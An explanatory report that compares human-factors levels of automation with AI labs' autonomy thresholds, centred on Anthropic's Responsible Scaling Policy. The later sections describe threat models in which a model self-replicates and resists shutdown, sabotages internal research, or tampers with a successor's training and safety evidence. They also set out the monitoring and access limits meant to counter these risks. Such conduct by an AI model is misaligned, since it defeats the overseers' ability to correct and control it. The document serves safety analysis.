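# Levels of automation and AI labs' autonomy thresholds compared

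## What the two kinds of scheme set out to measure

Levels of automation rank machines by how much of the deciding and acting in a task the machine does instead of a person. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have applied such levels since the 1970s to undersea vehicles, aircraft, factories and cars. Since 2023, AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have published safety frameworks, which link what a model can do to the precautions the company will take. These frameworks contain autonomy thresholds, which look similar to levels of automation. A model reaches a threshold when it can do, or does, a certain amount with little human direction.

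A thermostat turns a boiler on and off all winter without anyone's approval, but it can do almost nothing else. A very able AI model could do far more, but might have to get a person's approval before every step. It is not obvious which of the two has more autonomy.

### Capability, authority and use

The word "autonomy" is confusing because it covers three different facts about a system: its capability (what it could do), its authority (what it is allowed to do without a person), and its use (what people actually rely on it to do).

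Published definitions of autonomy often blur the line between capability and authority. *INSYTE*, a scheme by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues for classifying AI systems, defines autonomy as the capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly refers to acting without external direction. Both definitions combine a capacity with an absence of control, so they don't make clear how to classify a capable model that is closely supervised. The meaning of independence also varies. As Porter and colleagues note, some existing schemes judge it by whether the system decides and acts without a person, some by how rarely a person has to step in, and some by how long the system can run unattended.

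*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates an AI system's autonomy from its capability. It compares a system whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background of an application without supervision, with one that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. Under the paper's definition, the calculator system has more autonomy, because autonomy is a design decision. A developer can use the same model, tools and working environment to build either a system that constantly consults its user or one that rarely does. But the definition allows the "user" to be another AI system, so a program that checks in at every step might do so without involving a person. Anyone studying how authority is divided between people and machines therefore has to ask specifically what a system has authority to do without a person.

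Organisations routinely separate ability from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who could do a job unaided but must still get approval first. The paper treats capability as an upper bound on authority. Below that bound, the organisation decides how much authority to grant according to what could go wrong, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. A strong system may therefore get very little authority, while a weak one, like the thermostat, may act freely within a narrow job. The upper bound is a rule of prudence that nothing enforces, so a shop can let a chatbot grant refunds even if the chatbot can't judge the requests.

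How people use a system can differ from both what it is permitted to do and what it is capable of. An editor may be required to approve every correction that a spelling program suggests, but press "accept all" each time without reading. The editor still has formal authority, but in practice the publisher is relying on the program. In other cases, a firm gives a capable system wide permissions but the staff don't use it.

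Capability, authority and use each require a different kind of evidence. Tests can show capability, while establishing authority requires reading settings, contracts and access rights. Only records can establish use, and they also capture things that tests leave out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, describes capability tests as idealised, with no human interaction or real consequences, whereas logs of ordinary work show the model pausing for questions and users interrupting it.

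### The parts of authority

Authority consists of several powers, which different parties can hold. Suppose an office has an AI system book staff travel. A person or a machine has to propose flights, choose one, approve the purchase and buy the ticket. A person may also have the power to veto a purchase or stop the system mid-job, or may only have the right to be told what it did.

Approval and veto both let a person block an action, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Without a response, a system that needs approval won't buy the ticket, but one subject only to a veto will. A veto is therefore little use to someone who is asleep, busy or slower than the machine. Stopping differs from both because it ends a run of actions that may be half complete, with the outbound flight paid for but not the return. The right to be informed depends on timing, since notice before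 the purchase leaves time for a veto, while after it the person can only try to fix any problems.

The thermostat and the closely supervised model divide these powers as follows.

| Power | Thermostat | Able model that must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Nobody: the device goes straight to acting | The model |
| Choosing | The device, between on and off | The person, who can take the model's suggestion or another |
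| Approving | Nobody | The person, before every step |
| Acting | The device | The model, once the person agrees |
| Vetoing | Nobody: there is no pause in which to object | The person, by withholding approval |
| Stopping | The householder, at the switch | The person, at any time |
| Being informed | Nobody, beyond the noise of the boiler | The person, about every step |

Two more powers underlie the ones in the table. One is setting the goal, as a householder does by choosing the temperature. The other is changing who holds the other powers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, requires its user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Switching changes the tool's authority but not its capability, and the user can still oversee the tool by interrupting it. An AI system that could edit its own permissions would be very different, because it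 would hold this second power itself, whatever its current settings.

### General-purpose agents and scaffolds

The labs' thresholds concern systems that many people call AI agents, though they don't agree on what the term means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's is about accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's is about a language model directing its own process and use of tools. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, including commands, in response to instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as such a model run in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, but nobody has fixed a general-purpose agent's tasks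 in advance, so the same agent might draft a contract in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon.

A model on its own only produces output, and the software that turns that output into action is called the scaffold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scaffolding consists of the tools an agent can use, such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and the code that connects them to the model. Reid and colleagues divide this software into a "harness", which runs the loop and may include the points at which a person must give approval, and a "scaffold", which adds tools and services. In the broader sense, a scaffold includes the tools, memory, permissions and approval points.

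Scaffolds matter for classification because the same model can run in many of them. A model that can only answer in a plain chat window can book flights when it has a browser and a company credit card. Capability therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a good scaffold can make the same model more capable. Authority depends mostly on the scaffold and the people who configure it, so readers can learn little about authority from a description of the model alone.

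Scaffolds also differ in how firmly they enforce a limit. The office could instruct its travel agent never to buy without asking but still give it the card details, so the limit would hold only if the model obeyed. Or it could withhold the card details until a person approves the purchase. The agent has the same permission in both cases, but only the second arrangement prevents it from exceeding that permission. A model's habit of asking doesn't limit its authority. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which may be useful, but a model that asks because of its training could have gone ahead without asking.

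### Who made the schemes, and for what decision

Human factors researchers wrote their schemes for designers. The designer of a cockpit or control room starts with a list of functions and an operator, and has to decide which functions to automate and how far. Porter and colleagues trace the first such classification to factory floors in the 1950s. The best-known early scale appeared in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Such schemes have since also helped engineers, regulators and companies compare systems and plan their development. A designer uses them to classify an arrangement of a task, a machine and an operator, chiefly by how authority is divided between the operator and the machine.

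The labs wrote their thresholds to help themselves decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft or limits on who may use it and how. They classify the model itself, and may do so before anyone knows which scaffolds customers will build around it or what they will ask it to do. A lab cannot yet tell how much authority those future agents will have, but it can test what the model is able to do. This is one reason the thresholds lean towards capability, with use as a supplement.

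The two kinds of scheme are not entirely separate. Some writers on AI governance have borrowed the form of the human factors scales for a purpose closer to the labs'. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, for example, recommends using levels of autonomy to decide where an agent needs oversight and what kind. Zheng and colleagues wrote their levels for a company's internal review of AI projects. A scheme that works well for one of these decisions may work badly for another. A designer may know that a model could run a whole project alone and still have to decide whether to let it. If a lab knows only that a customer approves every step, it can't tell what the model could do without those approvals.

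### Judging a scale

Most of these schemes produce ordinal scales, the term *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses for recent rankings of agent autonomy. An ordinal scale puts things in order but doesn't measure the distance between them. For example, a menu may mark dishes with one, two or three chillies. Three is hotter than two, but the jump from two to three may be far bigger than the jump from one to two. This makes some ordinary arithmetic, such as averaging, meaningless. If one couple orders a one-chilli dish and a three-chilli dish, and another orders two two-chilli dishes, both average two. If the restaurant relabels its three-chilli dish as ten, the order and the food stay the same, but the first couple's average rises to 5.5. For the same reason, it makes no sense to say that a machine at level 4 is twice as automated as one at level 2.

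A scale is also of little use if two competent people apply it to the same system and come back with different ranks. Rater agreement is the degree to which they match. Two driving examiners who sit in the same car should usually reach the same verdict. The raw percentage of matches can flatter them, however. If each examiner passes 90 per cent of candidates, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

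κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If examiners agree on 91 per cent of candidates and would agree on 82 per cent by chance, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Versions of kappa for ordinal scales count a disagreement between neighbouring ranks as less serious than one between distant ranks. Examiners with high agreement can still be wrong, because they may share a mistake.

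A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick two main ways a test can fall short. It can leave out part of what it claims to cover, like a driving test that never leaves an empty car park. Or its scores can depend on something else, as when a written driving test in difficult language fails people who drive well but read poorly. A test of whether a model can work unaided would cover too little if it contained only short programming tasks, and its scores would be too high if the model had already seen the answers.

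Nobody can check whether a measure is valid until they have defined what it should measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a sequence, taken from other researchers' work, in which researchers start with a loose background concept, make it precise, and then build an instrument to measure it. Autonomy is a loose background concept that could be made precise as capability, authority or use, and an excellent measure of capability would be a poor measure of authority.

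Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later outcomes. It is a form of what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls criterion validity, the correlation of a score with some outside standard. If a driving test has predictive validity, drivers who do well in it should go on to have fewer crashes. A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, an insurer may forecast claims quite well from a driver's postcode, even though a postcode doesn't measure driving skill.

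*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* follows standard testing theory in treating any kind of validity as a property of a particular use of the scores, not of the test itself. The argument for a use has to go from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real world, and from there to a decision. The last step for a lab's threshold is from what a model could do at work to the safeguards it needs, while for a designer's level it is from the proposed division of labour to how well operator and machine will perform together.

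It is hard to check whether test results predict actual harm. Learners who fail a driving test stay off the road, so there are no crash records to show whether the examiner was right about them. Similarly, a model that crosses a lab's threshold gets stronger safeguards, so if no harm follows, that could be because the safeguards worked or because the model was never dangerous.

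## The human factors scales and how they divide authority

### Dividing tasks by strength

Before anyone ranked automation by level, engineers tried to divide work between people and machines by what each does better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the best-known comparison for a 1951 report on air traffic control. On Fitts's list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and reasoning from rules to their consequences.

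A designer who follows Fitts's list gives each function entirely to a person or entirely to a machine, depending on which does it better. This determines who acts, but not who has to give permission or who can intervene. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes how designers who consider only the machine's abilities automate everything they can and leave the operator with a fragmented set of leftover tasks that is hard to train anyone to do.

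### Ten levels for a single decision

In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth. Jobs on the seabed varied too much for a machine with a fixed routine, and nobody could build a robot that would do them alone. So Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), needed something between manual control and full automation. The practical option was to add some computer help to a vehicle that a person operated remotely.

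For example, in a system under development in their laboratory, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, save the sequence, and later press a button to have the computer repeat it. To take back control, the operator pulled the control stick or pressed a stop button. This is an example of trading control, in which one party hands the task to the other. If the computer had instead steadied the arm while the operator guided it, the two would have been sharing control. De Winter (2022) credits Sheridan and Verplank with first addressing this distinction, which also matters for cars.

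Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how a person and a computer handle one decision. According to Kaber and Endsley, the levels come from assigning five functions to either the person or the computer: getting the options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the other party about it. The original table runs three pages, so the version here is a condensed paraphrase, with a column added for the veto.

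| Level in the 1978 report | Finds options | Chooses | Approves | Starts the action | Can veto | Is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | No need |
| 2. The computer helps by working out the options | Computer | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person, beforehand |
| 3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | Computer | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person, beforehand |
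| 4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Computer | Computer | Person | Person | Person | Person, beforehand |
| 5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Computer | Computer | Person | Computer | Person, by withholding approval | Person, beforehand |
| 6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | Computer | Computer | Nobody has to | Computer | Person, until the time runs out | Person, beforehand |
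| 7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Nobody | Person, afterwards |
| 8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Nobody | Person, on asking |
| 9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Nobody | Person, if the computer so decides |
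| 10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, if the computer so decides |

The steps between these levels differ in kind. From level 1 to level 4, the computer gives more and more advice. In an office that uses a computer to arrange travel, it would list flights at level 2, list them and recommend one at level 3, and propose only one at level 4. At each of these levels, an employee would still have to start the purchase.

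At level 5 the computer makes the purchase itself, but only if the employee approves. At level 6 the computer makes the purchase unless the employee vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards, the employee can't block the purchase.

Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same power over the ticket and differ only in what the employee finds out. The right to ask at level 8 is of little use to an employee who has no reason to suspect that anything has happened. At level 10, the computer also decides whether anyone needs a trip. The levels below 4 differ mainly in the advice the computer gives, so most of the transfer of control over the action takes place between levels 4 and 7.

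Because a level applies to a single decision, one system can operate at several levels, and a single number for the whole system would hide the differences. The travel system might only list hotels (level 2) but rebook cancelled flights without asking and report afterwards (level 7).

### How the wording changed

Most later authors cite a shorter version of the list, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published in a paper on types and levels of automation. Sheridan co-wrote both versions. The two have the same number of levels in a similar order, but the wording of five levels differs enough to affect how someone would classify a system.

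| Level | 1978 report | Shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, and the computer carries out the decision | The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts |
| 3 | The computer helps find options and recommends one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The computer suggests one option |
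| 6 | The computer gives the person plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a restricted time to veto |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

The change at level 6 matters most for authority. "Plenty of time" implies that the person can really use the veto. A two-second countdown would satisfy the shortened wording, although few people could read the message, judge the action and object in that time.

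Level 1 also changed. In the 1978 scale, the computer follows instructions at this level, like the arm that repeats a saved sequence, but in the shortened scale it gives no help at all. The shortened scale therefore has no obvious place for a machine that follows instructions but never offers advice. At level 10 of the 1978 scale, the computer might still choose to tell the person what it had done.

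Both versions still appear, sometimes in the same work. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) prints the shortened list, in which level 1 has no computer assistance, but describes the 1978 scale as one in which the computer takes over at the lowest levels to carry out the person's decision. Two online reference works for engineers, Designing Buildings and PetroWiki, also give lists in which a machine carries out the decision at level 1.

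Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, credit the ten levels to the 1978 report but use the shortened wording. They also reproduce a grouping by O'Neill and colleagues, who count levels 1 to 4 as no autonomy, 5 and 6 as partial autonomy, and 7 to 10 as high autonomy. These boundaries are sensible because the computer starts acting at level 5 and the person loses the power to block it at level 7. But the middle group combines a system that waits for approval with one that goes ahead unless someone objects.

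*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

### Separating the stages of a task

Both lists focus on the decision and cover very little of what comes before it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

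Air traffic control illustrates the stages. Radar and software collect the positions of aircraft (information acquisition). Other software projects their paths and warns when two will pass too close together (analysis). A more automated system would also recommend that one aircraft turn left, which is part of selecting the action. If it then sent the instruction to the cockpit, it would be carrying out the action. A control centre might automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the last two to the controller.

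The shortened ten-level list applies mainly to one of the four stages. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* shows that the list is titled "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection" in the 2000 paper. Using it to rank a whole system goes well beyond that stage.

With four stages, a system has a profile instead of a single rank. If each stage is rated from 1 to 10, an information system rated (8, 7, 2, 2) gathers and interprets data with little help but leaves the decision and the action mostly to a person. A machine rated (2, 2, 7, 8) relies on people to gather and interpret the data, then decides and acts with little help. Both average 4.75, yet they divide the work in nearly opposite ways. Without a rule for weighing the stages, one system counts as more automated than another only if it rates at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Researchers have since proposed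 such a rule, called the degree of automation, which increases when the level of automation is higher or when automation is applied at a later stage.

Even the early stages, in which a machine only gathers and sorts information, can involve authority, because whoever controls the information can limit other people's choices. If the travel system leaves out every flight above a certain price, the employee still chooses and approves, but only from the flights on the screen. The software has taken over part of the power to propose, even though nobody's formal permissions have changed.

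Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as a guide for designers, and supplied criteria for choosing the levels. The primary criteria concern the effects on the operator:

- mental workload, or how much effort the job demands;
- situation awareness, or how well the operator perceives and understands what is happening and can foresee what comes next;
- complacency, or trusting the machine so much that checking lapses;
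- skill degradation, or the loss of abilities that the operator no longer practises.

The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers its likely effect on these four. For example, automatic analysis may relieve an overloaded controller, while automatic decisions may leave the same controller with a poor idea of why the aircraft are where they are. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the system fits with others. A designer may have to repeat this evaluation, because a level that suits the operator may depend on software that fails too often.

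These criteria explain why the model has no generally best level. An unreliable system that recommends films does little harm, and the viewer can ignore it. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that directs aircraft, particularly if the controller has stopped checking. Capability matters because it affects reliability, which the designer weighs alongside the consequences of errors and the state of the operator before granting any authority.

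### Sharing each function

Mica Endsley and David Kaber mainly wanted to keep the operator involved. They describe three jobs that automation tends to leave people with: supervising a computer controller, monitoring displays for trouble, and reviewing another controller's actions to accept or reject them. All three take the operator out of direct control. The operator may then notice a fault late, not know what to do about it, or have lost the manual skill to do it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kaber looked for intermediate arrangements in which the operator and the computer would both take an active part.

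Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, set out in full in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), has four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to perceive the state of the system. Generating means formulating options or strategies, selecting means deciding on one of them, and implementing means carrying it out. Each function belongs to the person, the computer or both.

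| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
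| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber intended the levels for piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remote operation. In all these fields, operators must divide their attention among several tasks and have little time. A pilot who sets a heading and leaves the autopilot to fly it is working close to the batch processing level.

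The rows are more informative than the names. Under decision support, the computer offers options, the person can add others, and the computer carries out the one the person selects. In a rigid system, the person also selects, but only from the computer's list. Under blended decision making, the computer selects an option and carries it out if the person consents, which is closest to level 5 in the 1978 report.

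At level 9, supervisory control, the computer generates options, selects one and implements it, while the person watches and can step in. At level 10 the person has no part and can't intervene. The table shows this difference only in the monitoring column, where "both" becomes "computer", so someone who reads only the table could easily miss that the person can no longer stop the machine.

Each of the four functions can be assigned to the person, the computer or both, which allows 81 arrangements. The taxonomy names ten of them. The computer's share of a function does not always rise with the level. Implementation passes to the computer at level 3 and becomes joint again at level 4. Selection is joint at level 6 and returns to the person at level 7. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selection, but the person regains a part in generating options. The order of the levels therefore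 depends on a judgement about which functions matter more.

The same arrangement can also rank differently on different scales, so anyone who reports that a system is "at level 3" has to name the scale. For example, when a person makes every decision and a computer carries them out, the arrangement is at level 1 in the 1978 report and at level 3 in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy.

### Dividing the work of driving

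The public is most likely to have heard of the levels for cars. SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers, first issued them in January 2014 as J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is dated 30 April 2021, and a retailer of technical standards still listed it as the latest in March 2026. It replaced the June 2018 edition and kept the six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). SAE prepared the revision with the International Organization for Standardization.

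J3016 divides up the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Choosing a destination and deciding when to travel are not part of it. J3016 also defines the fallback, which is whoever takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed.

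| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
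| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Anywhere that a typical driver could manage |

The largest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the car may steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At level 3 the system does all of the driving in the conditions it is designed for, and the user can stop watching the road. According to the magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, SAE's chart marks this boundary by using different colours for the levels that need human supervision and those that don't.

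In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, the driver and the system share control at levels 1 and 2 because they work on the task together. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes shared control as essential at the intermediate levels, where the automation has to recognise when to step in and when to defer. At level 3 the driver and the system trade control, with the system driving alone until it asks the user to take over. The user isn't expected to watch but must be ready to respond. A level 4 system handles the failure itself, for example by pulling over and stopping. People had trouble telling levels 3 and 4 apart, and GlobalSpec reports that the 2021 edition gives more detail on the user who serves as the fallback.

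The only difference between levels 4 and 5 is the operational design domain. A shuttle that drives itself around one campus and a taxi that drives itself across a large city can both be at level 4, although the taxi has to handle far more. The level doesn't show how wide the domain is, so a useful description of a level 4 vehicle also has to include the conditions it can drive in.

J3016 levels also apply to individual features, not to whole cars. The same car might have a level 1 feature that keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and a level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams. The manufacturer assigns the level according to the role it designed the feature to play, not test results, so a level 4 feature may drive worse than a level 2 feature with an attentive driver.

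The J3016 levels don't measure authority in general. Automatic emergency braking can override the driver without permission, yet a car with no other automation is at level 0, because J3016 covers only systems that do part of the driving task on a sustained basis and emergency braking lasts a moment. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the decision to brake would be at level 7 or above, because the computer acts first and the driver finds out afterwards.

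Authority to stop the system also changes with the level. At levels 1 and 2, the system must disengage as soon as the driver asks. A level 4 or 5 system may delay, because switching off mid-manoeuvre with nobody at the wheel could cause a crash. J3016 is unusual among these schemes in letting a machine postpone a person's order to stop, and in justifying the delay on safety grounds.

SAE has tried to keep J3016 general. An interview published with SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) likens it to a constitution for driving-automation definitions, with other standards to cover details such as system architecture. Heavy Duty Trucking notes that the US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles.

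### Which powers each scale covers

The four schemes overlap most on who acts. They differ on permission and information because their designers had different problems to solve. Sheridan and Verplank were dividing single decisions between an operator and a computer, so their scale has levels for approval, veto and notice. Endsley and Kaber wanted operators to stay active, so they paid more attention to who does the work than to who may forbid it. Approving each movement of a car in traffic would be too slow to be useful, so J3016 sets out duties more than powers, specifying who has to watch and who has to take over. A driver at level 2 has to supervise even if the car has driven perfectly for months.

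All four schemes largely take the goal as given. Level 10 of the 1978 report comes closest to an exception, because the computer decides whether a job should be done. None of the schemes systematically covers the power to change the division of authority itself, for example by switching from requiring approval for every action to requiring it for none. In the table, the column for Parasuraman and colleagues includes the ten-level list they used for the decision stage.

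| Component of authority | Sheridan and Verplank | Parasuraman and colleagues | Endsley and Kaber | SAE J3016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Only at level 10 | No | No | No: the destination is outside the driving task |
| Proposing | Yes | Yes | Yes, as generating | No |
| Choosing | Yes | Yes | Yes, as selecting | Only within the driving task as a whole |
| Approving | Yes, chiefly at levels 4 and 5 | Yes, at the decision stage | Only in blended decision making | No |
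| Acting | Yes | Yes, as a separate stage | Yes, as implementing | Yes, as steering and speed control |
| Vetoing | Yes, at level 6 | Yes, at the decision stage | No separate entry | No |
| Stopping an action under way | No | No | Only in the descriptions of levels 9 and 10 | Yes, in the rules for disengaging |
| Being informed | Yes, at levels 6 to 10 | Yes, at the decision stage | No | Partly: a level 3 system has to ask the user to take over |
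| Changing who holds these powers | No | No | No | Partly: the user switches the system on, and a level 3 system can hand control back |
| Duty to watch or take over | No | No | Watching only, as monitoring | Yes |

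## The autonomy thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks

Most of the AI labs' autonomy thresholds depend on what a model can do, whatever its assigned job, while SAE's levels for cars reflect a feature's intended role. Once a model reaches a threshold, the lab is supposed to add safeguards or, in a few cases, stop developing the model until suitable safeguards exist.

Most of these thresholds address two worries. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control, finds the money to keep running and resists being shut down. The other is automated AI research, in which models improve AI faster than people can test and control the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had early thresholds for self-replication but have since given more weight to automated AI research.

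### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs the changes since its first version, published in September 2023. That version automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. Anthropic chose this threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024, the company had concluded that the abilities it first described didn't justify its next tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but wouldn't require the safeguards themselves.

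The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic feared that rapid advances would outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought that a model able to speed up AI research might be an early sign of automation in other fields. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher one required the effective scaling of AI systems to accelerate dramatically.

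If a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and explaining how the company had reduced those risks, according to its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). At this level, Anthropic was more worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company than about theft of the model. The risk of sabotage depends on what staff let the model do as well as on its abilities.

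Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The drawback is that the strictest safeguards are least certain to be adopted when competition is intense.

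### Reliance and access in Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

Anthropic's high-stakes threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals autonomously. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. The system doesn't need to have shown any inclination to do this. Anthropic considers what it could do if somebody directed it towards sabotage, deliberately or by accident.

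Anthropic expects the threshold to apply in the near term mostly to systems that AI companies use themselves. A model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. The threshold may later apply to government systems as well.

Because this threshold depends partly on access, a company can bring a system back below it without changing the model. The same model might meet the threshold when it maintains a lab's training software but fall well short when it answers customers' questions for a florist. The threshold resembles a level of automation in this respect, but it is much less precise about authority. An agent could have "extensive access" whether it needs a colleague's approval for every change or for none, although sabotage would be far easier if it needed none.

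For systems that meet the threshold, Anthropic commits to describing the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that every leading developer also make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first, a developer might simply argue that its systems can't. As the systems improve, it would need other evidence and precautions, such as code review, limits on what each system can access, and signs that the models don't tend to deceive people.

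The rules for Risk Reports contain another trigger, which requires the reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Whether this rule applies depends on how the company uses the model and how closely it supervises it, so it can't be determined by testing the model alone.

### Replacing researchers or doubling the pace

The threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. A model or group of models can cross the threshold in either of two ways.

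The first is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would count. The test is of capability, so models could meet it without Anthropic replacing anyone.

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of its pace. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which gives a ninefold "effective scale-up" (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly scale-up would have to rise to about 81-fold (9 × 9).

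It may seem that doubling ninefold progress should give 18-fold progress. But these gains multiply from year to year, like compound interest, so the pace depends on the logarithm of the scale-up:

pace relative to normal = log(yearly scale-up) / log(9)

An 18-fold scale-up is only about 1.3 times the normal pace, and a 27-fold one is 1.5 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81. That normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3), so progress in methods would have to triple in pace for overall progress to double.

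Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic made clear that it meant progress in overall capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily meet this threshold, because they might design twice as many experiments but have to wait for the same computers to run them.

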